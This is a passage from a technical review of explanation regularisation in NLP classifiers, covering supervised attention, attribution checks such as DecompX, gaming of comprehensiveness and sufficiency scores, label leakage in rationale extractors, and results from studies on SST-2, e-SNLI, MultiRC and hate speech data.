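| English: BERT, LIME | 0.436 | 0.008 |
| English: BERT with attention supervised by Mathew and colleagues, LIME | 0.500 | 0.004 |
| English: Eilertsen and colleagues | 0.417 | −0.013 |
| Portuguese: BERTimbau, LIME | 0.909 | 0.024 |
| Portuguese: BERTimbau, SHAP | 0.846 | 0.022 |
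| Portuguese: Eilertsen and colleagues | 0.454 | −0.036 |

Eilertsen and colleagues used BERTimbau, a Portuguese version of BERT, for their own Portuguese classifier. SHAP, like LIME, estimates each word's importance by running the classifier on altered texts. In both languages, the words with high supervised attention are enough for a confident prediction, and the classifier is slightly more confident with those words alone than with the full text. But removing them lowers its confidence less than removing the words LIME selects, and in Portuguese the difference is large. The words that receive little supervised attention apparently still contain evidence that the classifier can use to predict its label.

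One post in the English test data compares letting refugees into a country to letting rabid foxes into a chicken coop. Annotators labelled it hate speech and marked words such as "refugees", "rabid" and "foxes". Without supervision, the head spread its attention across other words, and the classifier gave hate speech a probability of 7%. With supervision, the head focused on the marked words and the probability rose to 39%. The classifier still predicted the wrong label, "offensive", with a probability of 60%.

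## Whether the model relies on the highlighted words

In Eilertsen and colleagues' hate speech classifier, the highlight loss depended only on the weights of one attention head. That head learned to favour the highlighted words, but the rest of the network could still use any word in the post.

*Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) tests whether training on human highlights makes a classifier rely more on the highlighted words. The paper calls an attribution method guided if the highlight loss compares its scores with the human highlights during training. If the classifier does rely more on the highlighted words, unguided methods should also give those words higher scores. If only the guided method's scores change, the classifier has lowered the loss without relying more on those words.

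### Checking with unguided methods

Ferreira and colleagues trained classifiers on SST-2, the two-label version of the short film reviews, with 6,920 training texts. They derived one highlight per review from existing annotations, using a rule from Carton and colleagues (2020). The encoder was a version of BigBird, as in UNIREX and REFER, and the highlight loss was the mean absolute error. They averaged results over 15 random seeds.

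They guided three attribution methods in turn:

- top-layer attention, the weights from the summary token to each word in the last layer, averaged over the heads;
- attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all the layers;
- input times gradient, which also depends on the whole network.

Top-layer attention is a local method because it covers one layer, while the other two are global. ALTI and DecompX, which are also global, served only as checks because they are too slow to use in training. Both trace how much each word contributes to the vectors inside the network. One version of DecompX also includes the classification head.

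The measure of plausibility was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen marked word gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unmarked one. Written as a percentage, 50 is chance and 100 is a perfect ranking. These are the results on the SST-2 validation data:

| Guided method | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input times gradient | ALTI | DecompX | DecompX with head |
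|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 58.5 |
| Top-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 58.4 |
| Rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Input times gradient | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 57.6 | 58.0 |

Guiding top-layer attention more than doubled its plausibility score, but the score for DecompX with the classification head stayed at about 58. Among the unguided methods, only ALTI changed noticeably, rising by 5.5 points. ALTI uses the last layer's attention weights, so at least part of this rise probably comes from the supervision of those weights.

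Ferreira and colleagues also compared how each method ranked the words before and after highlight supervision. When the supervision guided top-layer attention, only the rankings from top-layer attention changed much. When they measured plausibility layer by layer, it had improved only in the top layer.

Guiding the global methods hardly improved even their own plausibility. To find out why, Ferreira and colleagues trained models on the highlight loss alone to find its minimum, which was 0.030 for top-layer attention and 0.032 for rollout. Ordinary training with both losses reached 0.040 for top-layer attention but only 0.064 for rollout. They had chosen the settings by classification loss, which favoured models that gave little weight to the highlights. Raising the coefficient on the highlight loss as far as 100 brought that loss down to its minimum, but the classification loss rose, and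 it rose more for rollout than for top-layer attention.

### How lower layers can keep using other words

Top-layer attention connects the summary token to the vectors at each word's position. Every earlier layer has already mixed information from other positions into these vectors, so attention to the position of "stick" may pick up information from other words instead.

For example, a two-layer network might read only a summary token, "walking" and "stick", where a person highlighted "stick". In the first layer, the summary token attends only to "walking", and the position of "stick" puts 0.8 of its attention on "walking" and 0.2 on itself. In the second layer, the summary token attends only to the position of "stick". The top-layer explanation matches the highlight perfectly, with 1 for "stick" and 0 for "walking", although much of the information came from "walking".

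Rollout detects this by multiplying the attention weights across the layers. Each layer also passes a position's own vector forward unchanged, so rollout first averages each layer's attention weights A with the identity matrix I, giving 0.5A + 0.5I. After the first layer, the summary token's position consists of 0.5 summary token and 0.5 "walking", while the position of "stick" consists of 0.4 "walking" and 0.6 "stick". In the second layer, the summary token's position combines half of each, so its final shares are 0.45 for "walking", 0.30 for "stick" and 0.25 for the summary token.

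This network would have a low highlight loss on top-layer attention but a higher one on rollout, which training could lower only by changing the first layer as well. Ferreira and colleagues make the same point with the gradient. Rollout at each layer depends on rollout at the layer below, so its gradient has a term, absent for top-layer attention, that carries the correction down through the network.

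*Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still uses supervised attention as the explanation. It retrains the hate speech system of Eilertsen and colleagues with highlights that reflect disagreement between annotators. Replacing majority-vote highlights with graded ones, and changing the loss to match, raised token F1 on English posts from 0.651 to 0.681. Comprehensiveness fell from 0.417 to 0.406, and sufficiency improved from −0.013 to −0.033. These differences could be chance, because the study used one fixed random seed. The gain in token F1 also comes from the attention that was supervised, so it can't show whether the classifier relies more on the marked words.

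### Putting a cap on the highlight loss

Ferreira and colleagues then prevented training from neglecting the highlights. In a constrained version, they minimised the task loss subject to a limit b on the highlight loss:

minimise L_task, subject to L_highlight ≤ b

In practice, the coefficient on the highlight loss adjusts during training until the model respects the limit. They set b close to the lowest value that training on the highlight loss alone had reached. Plausibility on the SST-2 validation data was now as follows:

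| Guided method, with cap | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input times gradient | ALTI | DecompX | DecompX with head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 56.8 | 57.6 |
| Rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 76.9 |
| Input times gradient | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 64.8 | 61.3 |

When training guides rollout, every method gives the highlighted words much higher scores than it does in an ordinary classifier. DecompX's score rises from 57.5 to 81.3. Since DecompX played no part in training, this is good evidence that the classifier has changed which words it relies on. It also shows that the unguided methods can detect such a change, so their flat scores under ordinary training are some evidence that no such change happened there.

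However, macro F1 on the SST-2 test data fell from 94.4 to 91.1. When training guided top-layer attention instead, macro F1 was 94.5, even though the attention matched human highlights almost as closely as training could make it. The model could match them this closely because it hardly had to change anything else.

In the constrained experiment, a classifier pushed as far as possible towards the marked words got worse at this task. The experiment does not show whether a moderate push would help. The unmarked words in a film review include negations, contrasts and remarks about the plot, so a classifier that largely ignores them loses real evidence along with any shortcuts.

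### The same classifiers on unfamiliar reviews

Explanation regularisation is supposed to help most on data unlike the training data. Ferreira and colleagues tested the classifiers on long film reviews (Movies), business reviews (Yelp), IMDB film reviews, and Amazon reviews of films and television. The table shows macro F1.

| Guided method | SST-2 test | Movies | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
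| None | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
| Top-layer attention | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| Rollout | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 | 84.2 |
| Input times gradient | 94.1 | 91.1 | 94.7 | 91.3 | 84.3 |
| Top-layer attention, with cap | 94.5 | 90.6 | 94.5 | 90.7 | 83.4 |
| Rollout, with cap | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 81.4 |
| Input times gradient, with cap | 91.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 80.0 |

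Guiding top-layer attention without a cap raised the average score on each of the four unfamiliar datasets, by 0.2 to 2.1 points. The largest gain, on Movies, is the least certain, because the ordinary classifier's scores there had a standard deviation of 4.4 points. By a rough calculation from the standard deviations, only the Yelp gain is more than twice its standard error. Ferreira and colleagues observe that much of the improvement came from fewer runs doing badly.

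Greater reliance on the marked words probably did not cause these gains, because DecompX detected almost no increase in that reliance. The cap is further evidence against this explanation, since it made top-layer attention look even more human, yet the gains mostly disappeared. Supervising attention may stabilise training regardless of which words people marked, but Ferreira and colleagues did not test this, which they could have done by supervising attention with random words.

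The classifier that did come to rely on the highlighted words, with rollout guided and capped, scored below the ordinary classifier on every dataset. It scored 3.3 points lower on the SST-2 test and 1.5 to 2.5 points lower on unfamiliar reviews. The smaller drop on unfamiliar reviews is what one would expect if some of the evidence it gave up were specific to SST-2. With input times gradient guided and capped, however, the drop was larger on unfamiliar data than on SST-2, and F1 on Movies varied between runs with a standard deviation of 15 points.

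Ferreira and colleagues also looked for a way to identify the runs that would do well on other datasets. Neither F1 on the SST-2 validation data nor plausibility on SST-2, as measured by DecompX, predicted F1 on Movies. They then measured plausibility on the unfamiliar reviews, using human highlights for Movies and a language model's highlights, which they had corrected, for 50 Yelp reviews. This didn't correlate with F1 either. On this evidence, choosing the run with the most human-like explanations would not give a developer a more robust classifier.

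The study covers one task and one pre-trained encoder. Ferreira and colleagues think other tasks are unlikely to behave differently, since the problem lies in the method, but sentiment may be a special case. A single word such as "dull" can determine the label of a review, while e-SNLI requires comparing words across two sentences. Their argument about lower layers should also apply to e-SNLI, but the accuracy loss may differ in size.

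They did not test extractors with their own weights, such as those in UNIREX and REFER. For those systems, the argument that the model relies on the highlighted words depends on the faithfulness loss. The evidence that this loss works consists of comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores, which have their own problems.

### Scores that are also training losses

UNIREX and REFER train the task model on objectives similar to the two scores later used to measure its faithfulness. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed how much such scores can rise while the classifier's predictions and explanations stay the same. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it.

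Their method wraps a trained classifier in a second program. A detector, itself a BERT model, first judges whether the input is a full text, the selected words alone, or the words left after removing the selection. For the last two, it also identifies the label that the classifier had predicted. The program then acts on the detector's verdict:

1. If the input is a full text, it returns the classifier's own prediction.
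2. If the input is the selected words for some label, it returns a confidence of 1 in that label.
3. If the input is the leftover words for some label, it returns a confidence of 0 in that label.

Suppose the classifier is 0.7 confident that "I like this movie. The acting is great." is positive, and 0.4 confident without the selected words. Comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. The wrapper lowers the confidence without the selected words to 0, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7. It also raises the confidence on the selected words alone to 1, so sufficiency becomes 0.7 − 1 = −0.3. Both scores are the best possible for a classifier with this confidence, yet the wrapper doesn't change the classifier's output on ordinary reviews.

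On the long film reviews, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of attention from 0.18 to 0.89, and macro F1 stayed at 92.4. The classifier's average confidence without the selected words had been 78%, so it could fall a long way. Sufficiency had less room to improve because confidence on the selected words alone was already 86%. With the wrapper, even randomly selected words reached a comprehensiveness of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for LIME without it. The wrapper produced these gains even though the detector's accuracy on these reviews was only 85% to 94%, depending on the explanation method.

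The faithfulness loss rewards the same pattern of outputs. The task model can produce this pattern by basing its decisions on the selected words, as Chan and colleagues intend. It can also learn to respond with low confidence to ungrammatical fragments such as "An adult dressed in black a", while treating full texts as before. Both solutions can produce the same scores, and UNIREX scores similarly on comprehensiveness with real and inverted highlights, which is consistent with both.

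The wrapper result may not apply to UNIREX and REFER, because Hsia and colleagues built their wrapper on purpose and nobody has shown that ordinary training finds a similar solution. A task model uses the same weights for full and truncated texts, so what it learns from one probably affects the other. Hsia and colleagues argue that a useful benchmark should be hard to optimise without making real progress, and that these two scores are easy to optimise without it. They don't object to optimising a score in itself.

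*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) describes a slower version of the same problem. A score may track explanation quality among the systems that existed when researchers validated it, but it may stop doing so among later systems designed to maximise it. On this view, comprehensiveness could be a fair way to compare LIME with attention on an ordinary classifier, but a poor way to compare either with a model trained with comprehensiveness in its loss.

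Leaving one of the two scores out of training is a partial remedy. When Chan and colleagues did this on SST, each loss mainly improved the score it targeted. If the model had shifted its reliance to the selected words, training on either loss should have improved both scores more evenly.

### Texts with missing words

Mihaila's first objection to faithfulness scores was that a classifier's confidence may fall simply because a text with missing words differs from its training data.

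Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) put the objection more precisely in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Removing the words does cause the drop in a given trained model's confidence. But the model was not trained on inputs with words removed, so its response to them depends on accidents such as the random seed. They give the example of a classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. To measure a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with a mask token, which never appeared in training. The importance of every word then depends on the model's confidence for the mask token, which reflects nothing the model learned about sentiment.

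The method of removing words also matters. Hase and colleagues compared several methods, including deletion, which DeYoung and colleagues' benchmark uses, and masking the network's attention to the removed positions. When the same random words were removed, the encoder RoBERTa was up to 4.7 points less accurate on SST-2 with deletion than with attention masking.

To solve this, they propose also training the models on truncated texts. For every training text, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets but made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on truncated texts.

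Training on the random copies also changed the scores, sometimes enough to reverse a ranking. On SNLI, Anchors, an explanation method that searches for words that keep the prediction stable, had a better (lower) sufficiency than LIME on ordinary models (0.119 against 0.200). On models trained with the random copies, LIME did better (0.271 against 0.310). Even picking the best of many random selections scored −0.015 on the ordinary models, but 0.154 after the additional training. Hase and colleagues conclude that the scores are easier to optimise when truncated texts are unfamiliar to the model, because some fragments happen to push its confidence close to 0 or 1.

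The faithfulness loss in UNIREX also trains the model on truncated texts. Hase and colleagues remove words at random and always train the model to predict the correct label, whereas UNIREX trains it to be less confident when the extractor's selection is missing. Versions of UNIREX with and without this loss therefore also differ in whether they were trained on truncated texts. Training both on the same copies with words removed at random would reduce much of that difference, but none of the experiments on UNIREX or REFER did this.

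### Labels passed through the choice of words

An extractor that reads the whole text can predict the label and encode it in its selection. Hsia and colleagues describe an extractor that selects a full stop when a text is positive and a comma when it is negative. Take two invented reviews, "Well acted, and funny." and "Badly acted, and dull." Each contains one comma and one full stop. The extractor passes on only the full stop from the positive review and only the comma from the negative one. A classifier trained on these selections learns which mark goes with which label and is right every time.

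Sufficiency is perfect because the classifier needs only the highlight. Comprehensiveness may be nearly perfect as well. The text left over from the negative review includes the full stop, which the classifier has learned to treat as a sign of a positive review, so its confidence in "negative" falls sharply when it is given only that text. Yet the explanation doesn't show that the extractor made the decision by reading "badly" and "dull".

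A less obvious code would be just as effective. The 14-word pair about the stick has 364 possible selections of three words, and a code needs only three of those selections, one for each e-SNLI label. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove that training can favour such codes. If the text fully determines the label, there are no more labels than words, and the loss includes a penalty that grows with the number of selected words, then an extractor that selects at most one word achieves the lowest loss. It can assign a different position to each label, so the classifier predicts perfectly and the penalty is smaller than for an honest explanation that needs three words.

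In an experiment on images of handwritten digits, L2X, a system that trains its extractor and classifier together, selected a single pixel per image and still identified 96.0% of the digits. The brightness of one pixel cannot distinguish ten digits, so the classifier must have relied on the pixel's position.

Jethani and colleagues also prove that such systems can omit a word or feature that determines which others matter. For example, a blood test for heart damage may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more relevant to a patient's risk. The extractor can use the blood test to select the relevant image but leave the test out of the explanation. In artificial data with one such feature, L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases, depending on the dataset, although it mattered in every case.

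On IMDB reviews, Jacovi and Goldberg used the positions of the selected words to predict each system's decisions. They were right 69% of the time for Lei and his co-authors' jointly trained system and 54% of the time for FRESH, compared with 50% for guessing. On a news dataset, they tried counts of punctuation marks, capital letters and selected tokens instead. Accuracy was 41% when the counts came from the full texts and 47% when they came from the words that the jointly trained system had selected. These results are consistent with the theory that joint training encourages leakage, though some of the signal could merely reflect where the evidence appears in a text.

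Highlight supervision makes arbitrary codes less likely, because the highlight loss penalises an extractor that signals the label by selecting punctuation, for example. The extractor could still signal the label through its choice among several plausible words, or by copying the different patterns that human highlights have for different labels. The risk is probably lower in UNIREX's Dual LM, where the faithfulness loss doesn't train the extractor. In REFER, the sufficiency loss trains both networks, so they can develop a code together. Such a code would bring sufficiency close to zero. REFER reports sufficiency close to zero, but Ghasemi Madani and Minervini did not test for leakage.

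Jethani and colleagues address this problem with a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, which learns to predict the label from random selections in which each feature has an even chance of being kept. Because EVAL-X never trains on the extractor's choices, it can't learn how those choices encode the label. In the example with the two reviews, the comma and the full stop occur equally often under both labels, so EVAL-X would be right about half the time. On the single pixels that L2X selected, its accuracy was 11.4%, close to guessing. Jethani and colleagues then trained an extractor, REAL-X, with a classifier that learns only from random selections. REAL-X's accuracy on the digits was 93.8%, and EVAL-X reached 86.7% on REAL-X's selections. Two radiologists who compared explanations for 50 chest X-rays gave REAL-X an average rank of 1.08 out of 4, against 3.57 for L2X.

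Hsia and colleagues also found a way to evade EVAL-X. They took the label predicted by a film review classifier and selected the words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training data, using no other information about the classifier. With ten words, EVAL-X was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the classifier. This is within the ten-point drop that Hsia and colleagues allowed before counting a method as detected. With one or five words, the drop exceeded ten points, so EVAL-X detected the method.

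An extractor trained on human highlights could pass EVAL-X for the same reason. EVAL-X tests whether the selected words are real evidence for the label. The extractor's words are, so EVAL-X can predict the label from them whether or not the task model used them. Hase and colleagues add that a separate evaluator can't establish what the task model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg's alternative, in which the classifier decides before the extractor selects, can't establish this either, because other words may have produced the decision.

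### What a convincing test would need

Unguided attribution methods are the easiest check to add, because they need no new data and no change to training. They should differ from the guided method as much as possible. ALTI is a weak check on supervised attention because it uses the same attention weights. DecompX is a better one because it also covers the parts of the network between the attention layers. But agreement among attribution methods is only indirect evidence of what the model relies on. Ferreira and colleagues justified their choice of methods partly by comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores, so the problems with those scores partly affect their check too.

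A fair comparison would also leave at least one faithfulness score out of the loss and train every model on randomly truncated texts to the same extent. Otherwise, a gain may come from training on the test format. When the extractor and the task model are trained together, an evaluator such as EVAL-X can detect whether the extractor is encoding the label in an arbitrary choice of words.

The most direct evidence would come from cues that researchers plant themselves, because they then know which words an attribution method should rank highest. In *"Will You Find These Shortcuts?"*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted word-based shortcuts using partly synthetic data. They found that some of the most popular methods did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while one that researchers had dismissed as too simplistic worked remarkably well for BERT. An unguided method should pass a test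 like this before anyone uses it to judge highlight supervision.

The same idea could test highlight supervision. Researchers could add one invented word to many of the positive training reviews and another to many of the negative ones, leaving both out of the highlights. After training, they would swap the two words in new reviews. If the predictions often reversed, the classifier would still be using the planted words, even if its explanations looked human. If the predictions held and unguided methods also gave the planted words low scores, the highlights would have changed what the classifier relies on. Planted words are simpler than many natural shortcuts, such as the overlap between premise and hypothesis, so a model could pass this test and still rely on a pattern that no single word reveals.

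## When highlights raise accuracy on familiar test data

Highlights can make a classifier more accurate only if they contain useful information that it hasn't already learned from the labels. A classifier trained on thousands of labelled texts may have little left to learn from highlights that would help it on in-distribution tests. It also has to apply what it learns from them to texts that nobody has highlighted.

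### Information that the labels lack

Hase and Bansal (2021) argue in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* that for some tasks, people may be unable to give any kind of explanation that adds to what a language model already knows or can work out. Language models learn a great deal from ordinary text before being trained on a particular task, and they can often infer from an input what the task requires.

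Hase and Bansal tested the argument on an artificial task in which they controlled how hard the useful information was to infer. Each input is a list of 20 whole numbers, and the label depends on whether one number occurs more often than another. The first number in the list is an index that stands for two pairs of numbers. The second number, always 1 or 2, selects the pair to count. Index 962, for example, stands for the pairs (80, 40) and (17, 27). With index 962 and a second number of 1, the label is 1 when the list contains more 80s than 40s. An explanation consists of the index and its two pairs.

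After training without explanations on 5,000 lists, ten for each of 500 indices, RoBERTa classified a little over 60% of new lists correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Adding a second network that learned to find relevant explanations in the training data raised accuracy above 98%. Without explanations, ten times as many labelled lists raised it to only 87%. But when there were just a few indices, and therefore many examples of each, RoBERTa did as well without explanations as when the input included the right pairs. Explanations helped in this task when there were few labels relative to the number of rules to learn.

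Hase and Bansal also tested whether explanations help when a shortcut fits the training labels. They made the relevant and irrelevant pairs always agree in training but only half the time in the test. Explanations did not lead the model to use the relevant pair. Even when the pairs also agreed only half the time in training, an explanation containing just the two relevant numbers left accuracy at about 75%, which a model can reach by answering 1 whenever either pair favours 1. RoBERTa had not been taught that the two extra numbers at the end of a list were the ones to count. A highlight loss partly avoids this problem because its formula fixes in advance how a highlight should change the attention weights or the extractor's scores. But Ferreira and colleagues' results suggest that these weights and scores can change while the model's decisions still depend on the same words.

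Hase and Bansal found no significant benefit from explanations on real data. They used e-SNLI and two datasets, TACRED and SemEval, in which the task is to name the relation between two things mentioned in a sentence. Across nine combinations of dataset and training size, explanations changed accuracy by between −0.35 and +0.63 points. By comparison, doubling the TACRED training sentences from 5,000 to 10,000 raised accuracy by 1.28 points, and going from 5,000 to 50,000 pairs on e-SNLI raised it by about three.

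Hase and Bansal conclude that at least one of six conditions must have failed, but they could not determine which. The most general condition is that the model can infer more from the input and explanation together than from the input alone. Three others are that explanations must be easy to find from the input, relevant to more than one example, and interpretable by the classifier. The last two are that the classifier and the network that finds the explanations must each be reasonably good before training starts on the other. The explanations were free text that the model read as extra input, so the result doesn't directly show what a highlight loss would do. TACRED and SemEval also had only about 200 explanations each.

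### Predicting from the highlighted words alone

*What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021) estimates more directly what highlights could add, by giving a trained BERT classifier only the words that people had marked in the test texts. If the classifier's accuracy rises, the unmarked words were misleading it, and a model that learned to ignore them might improve.

One text from MultiRC, the reading comprehension dataset, describes a girl named Susan who has five friends and calls all of them about her birthday party. The question is how many people Susan called, and the proposed answer is 5. A pipeline that had learned to select words without human highlights judged this answer false. When it saw only the text that a person had marked, it judged the answer true. Over whole datasets, the effect on the BERT classifier's accuracy varied:

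| Dataset | Accuracy on full texts | Accuracy on highlighted words only |
|---|---|---|
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 68.1% | 73.9% |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 90.2% | 89.4% |
| e-SNLI | 89.7% | 73.9% |

The scores in the last column may be too low, because BERT had never trained on texts with most of their words missing. Carton and colleagues therefore trained another version on both full and highlighted-only texts. This version was much more accurate on highlighted words than on full texts for MultiRC and e-SNLI, and slightly more accurate for FEVER. Its accuracy on the highlighted words in e-SNLI was close to 100%, probably because the marking rules let the highlights give away the label. A classifier can't use this clue on texts that nobody has marked.

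Carton and colleagues suggest that the true potential of highlights lies between the two estimates, so they expected highlights to help a good deal on MultiRC and a little on FEVER, and were unsure about e-SNLI.

The six-point gain on MultiRC is the net result of gains and losses. The ordinary BERT classifier predicted correctly from 74% of the human highlights and incorrectly from the other 26%. With the full text, it would have been right on 27% of that second group. Showing only the highlights therefore changes roughly 7% of all predictions from right to wrong and roughly 13% from wrong to right. A training method that could distinguish the helpful highlights from the harmful ones could raise accuracy by more than six points.

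### Why an exact match is a poor target

An ordinary highlight loss penalizes missing a marked word and selecting an unmarked one equally. To test whether the two errors are equally harmful, Carton and colleagues randomly removed or added words in the MultiRC highlights and gave the results to BERT. BERT was more accurate with the highlights than with the full text until about 40% of the highlighted words were gone. Adding irrelevant words did much less harm than removing the same number of marked ones. On FEVER and e-SNLI, the highlights helped only if they kept more than 90% of their words, which is hard for an extractor to achieve.

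Carton and colleagues then trained pipelines in which one BERT network selects words and another predicts the label. They tried four changes to the usual design:

- a greater penalty for missing marked words than for selecting unmarked ones;
- selecting whole sentences, by averaging the scores of the words in each sentence;
- tagging words as important or unimportant instead of hiding the unimportant ones, so that the predictor still reads the full text;
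- applying the highlight loss only to training texts that the predictor labels correctly from the human highlight alone.

The first change multiplies each marked word's share of the highlight loss:

L_highlight = (1/n) × Σ_t (1 + λ × h_t) × loss_t

Here n is the number of words, h_t is 1 for marked words and 0 for the rest, and loss_t is the cross-entropy for word t. In the best MultiRC model, λ was 4, so an error on a marked word added five times as much to the loss as the same error on an unmarked one.

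| Dataset | BERT, no highlights | Pipeline, no highlights | Pipeline, ordinary highlight loss | Best modified pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1% | 67.2% | 67.0% | 71.2% |
| FEVER | 90.2% | 88.3% | 90.7% | 91.5% |
| e-SNLI | 89.7% | 88.9% | 87.8% | 90.1% |

The ordinary highlight loss gave lower accuracy than plain BERT on two of the three datasets. The best modified pipelines beat BERT by 3.1 points on MultiRC, 1.3 on FEVER and 0.4 on e-SNLI. Carton and colleagues had expected this order. Only the gains on MultiRC and FEVER were statistically significant. On MultiRC, the modified pipeline selected 78% of the words that people had marked, up from 53% with the ordinary loss, but precision rose only from 42% to 45%.

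Carton and colleagues also estimated the average effect of each change across all the models they trained. The greater penalty for missing marked words was associated with accuracy gains of 1.7 points on MultiRC and 0.7 on FEVER. Selecting whole sentences helped only on MultiRC. Ignoring unhelpful highlights had no clear effect on MultiRC and lowered accuracy on e-SNLI by 3.2 points, although the analysis of helpful and harmful highlights had seemed to support doing so. The extractor became worse at matching both helpful and unhelpful highlights, perhaps because it had fewer to learn from.

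These gains are probably somewhat overstated. Each winning pipeline is the best of 72 combinations of settings (36 for e-SNLI), and the significance test compares the predictions of two trained models without measuring how much the results would vary if both were retrained. On e-SNLI, tagging words lowered accuracy by a point on average, yet the winning model used tagging, which suggests its selection was partly luck.

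All three winners use tags, so they read the full text, whereas the pipeline without human highlights hides the words it doesn't select. Some of their advantage may come from seeing the full text rather than from the highlights. Testing a pipeline that learned its own tags from labels alone would have shown how much.

Learning to select the right words can also raise accuracy only so far. On FEVER, the best pipeline reached 91.5% accuracy with its own selections and 91.6% with human highlights, so imitating people more closely could hardly have improved it. In one FEVER example, the claim is that Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros. The human highlight leaves out a statement that the company belongs to the Wanda Group. The best pipeline selected that statement but still predicted that the document supported the claim.

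MultiRC may have gained most because finding the evidence is a large part of the task. Its texts average 336 words and its highlights 52, and the classifier starts at only 68%. An e-SNLI pair has only about 24 words, and models can learn which ones matter from more than half a million labelled pairs. CoS-E questions are harder for the models than e-SNLI, but UNIREX and REFER showed no clear gain there either. Highlighting "friend" and "greeting" in a question does not provide the everyday knowledge needed to answer it.

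### One method on 14 tasks

Carton and colleagues' experiments cover three similar tasks and one encoder. Kamp and colleagues tested more tasks and four models with 110 to 160 million parameters each: BERT, a newer encoder called ModernBERT, and two models built to generate text, Pythia and GPT-Neo. They made 14 versions of tasks from six datasets and trained each model on each version three times with highlights and three times without.

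Eight of the versions came from datasets built for other purposes. In these, the model had to decide whether a sentence contained a certain kind of phrase or name, such as a person's name, and that phrase or name served as the highlight. The others covered film reviews, e-SNLI, hate speech with two kinds of highlights, and argument detection, in which the model had to decide whether a sentence contained an argument on a given topic. Argument detection had two versions, one that tested the models on the topics they had trained on and one that used new topics.

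Kamp and colleagues added a highlight loss on the last layer's attention weights. The table shows the percentage change in F1 for the six versions that did not involve phrases or names.

| Task | BERT | ModernBERT | Pythia | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments, same topics | +1 | +1 | −7 | −1 |
| Arguments, new topics | +14 | −3 | −7 | −3 |
| Film reviews (SST) | 0 | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Hate speech, words any annotator marked | +1 | +22 | +7 | +2 |
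| Hate speech, words all annotators marked | −1 | +14 | +3 | +2 |
| e-SNLI | 0 | −2 | 0 | −1 |

For the phrase and name tasks, the changes ranged from −5% to +5%. Average F1 improved in about half of the 56 combinations of model and version: six of the 14 versions for BERT, eight for ModernBERT, seven for Pythia and six for GPT-Neo. Kamp and colleagues also calculated 95% confidence intervals by resampling the three runs, though they advise caution about these because three runs are very few. By these intervals, F1 improved consistently on five versions for BERT, two for ModernBERT, three for Pythia and none for GPT-Neo. It declined consistently in six combinations, including e-SNLI for both ModernBERT and GPT-Neo.

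Training on highlights raised ModernBERT's F1 on hate speech by 22%, the largest improvement in the study, but only from 0.50 to about 0.61. This is still below the 0.66 that BERT reached without highlights. The highlights may have helped more by compensating for poor training than by giving the model new information about hate speech.

On arguments, BERT trained without highlights had an F1 of 0.81 on familiar topics and 0.69 on new ones. Kamp and colleagues explain that argument classifiers tend to learn the vocabulary of particular topics instead of how people argue. With highlights, BERT's F1 on new topics rose to about 0.79, which closed most of the gap, while its F1 on familiar topics rose by only 1%. This fits Joshi and colleagues' expectation that highlights matter most when a shortcut stops working. However, each of the other three models did slightly worse on new topics, on average,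 when trained on the same highlights. Combining each word with the words on both sides can't alone explain BERT's gain, because ModernBERT does this too.

Kamp and colleagues' results don't support their prediction that highlights would help most when the marked words alone were enough to predict the label. For BERT, datasets with better sufficiency (lower scores) tended to benefit more, but with only six datasets, the correlation of −0.49 between score and benefit could easily be chance (p = 0.33). For the other models, the relationship was weak or absent.

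Kamp and colleagues also compared individual texts and found, contrary to their expectations, that models were more often right on texts with high sufficiency scores, where the highlight alone was not enough. Part of this pattern follows from the formula, because they computed sufficiency for the correct label, not the predicted one. In a task with two labels, the score can exceed 0.5 only if the model's confidence in the correct label on the full text is above 0.5, which makes the prediction correct. Similarly, the score can fall below −0.5 only if the prediction is wrong. They observed exactly these thresholds for BERT on arguments. Extreme scores are therefore weak evidence of whether a highlight is useful for training.

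### Incomplete and disputed highlights

A highlight loss treats the human marks as correct, so the model also learns their mistakes and omissions. If an e-SNLI annotator stopped after marking one sufficient reason, the loss penalizes the model for using any other evidence in the sentence pair. CoS-E has only one annotator per question, so nobody can tell a careless mark from a reasonable difference of opinion.

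Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, scored human highlights in six datasets with metrics normally used for explanations produced by software. Many highlights did badly, for two reasons. Some leave out necessary information. For a fact-checking claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, the annotator marked the release date but not the album's title. Others are enough for a person but not for the classifier. In one e-SNLI pair, a man "sits" on a couch in the premise and is "laying down" on it in the hypothesis. The annotator marked "sits" and "laying", which are good evidence of a contradiction, but the classifier's confidence in its prediction almost vanished when it was given only those words.

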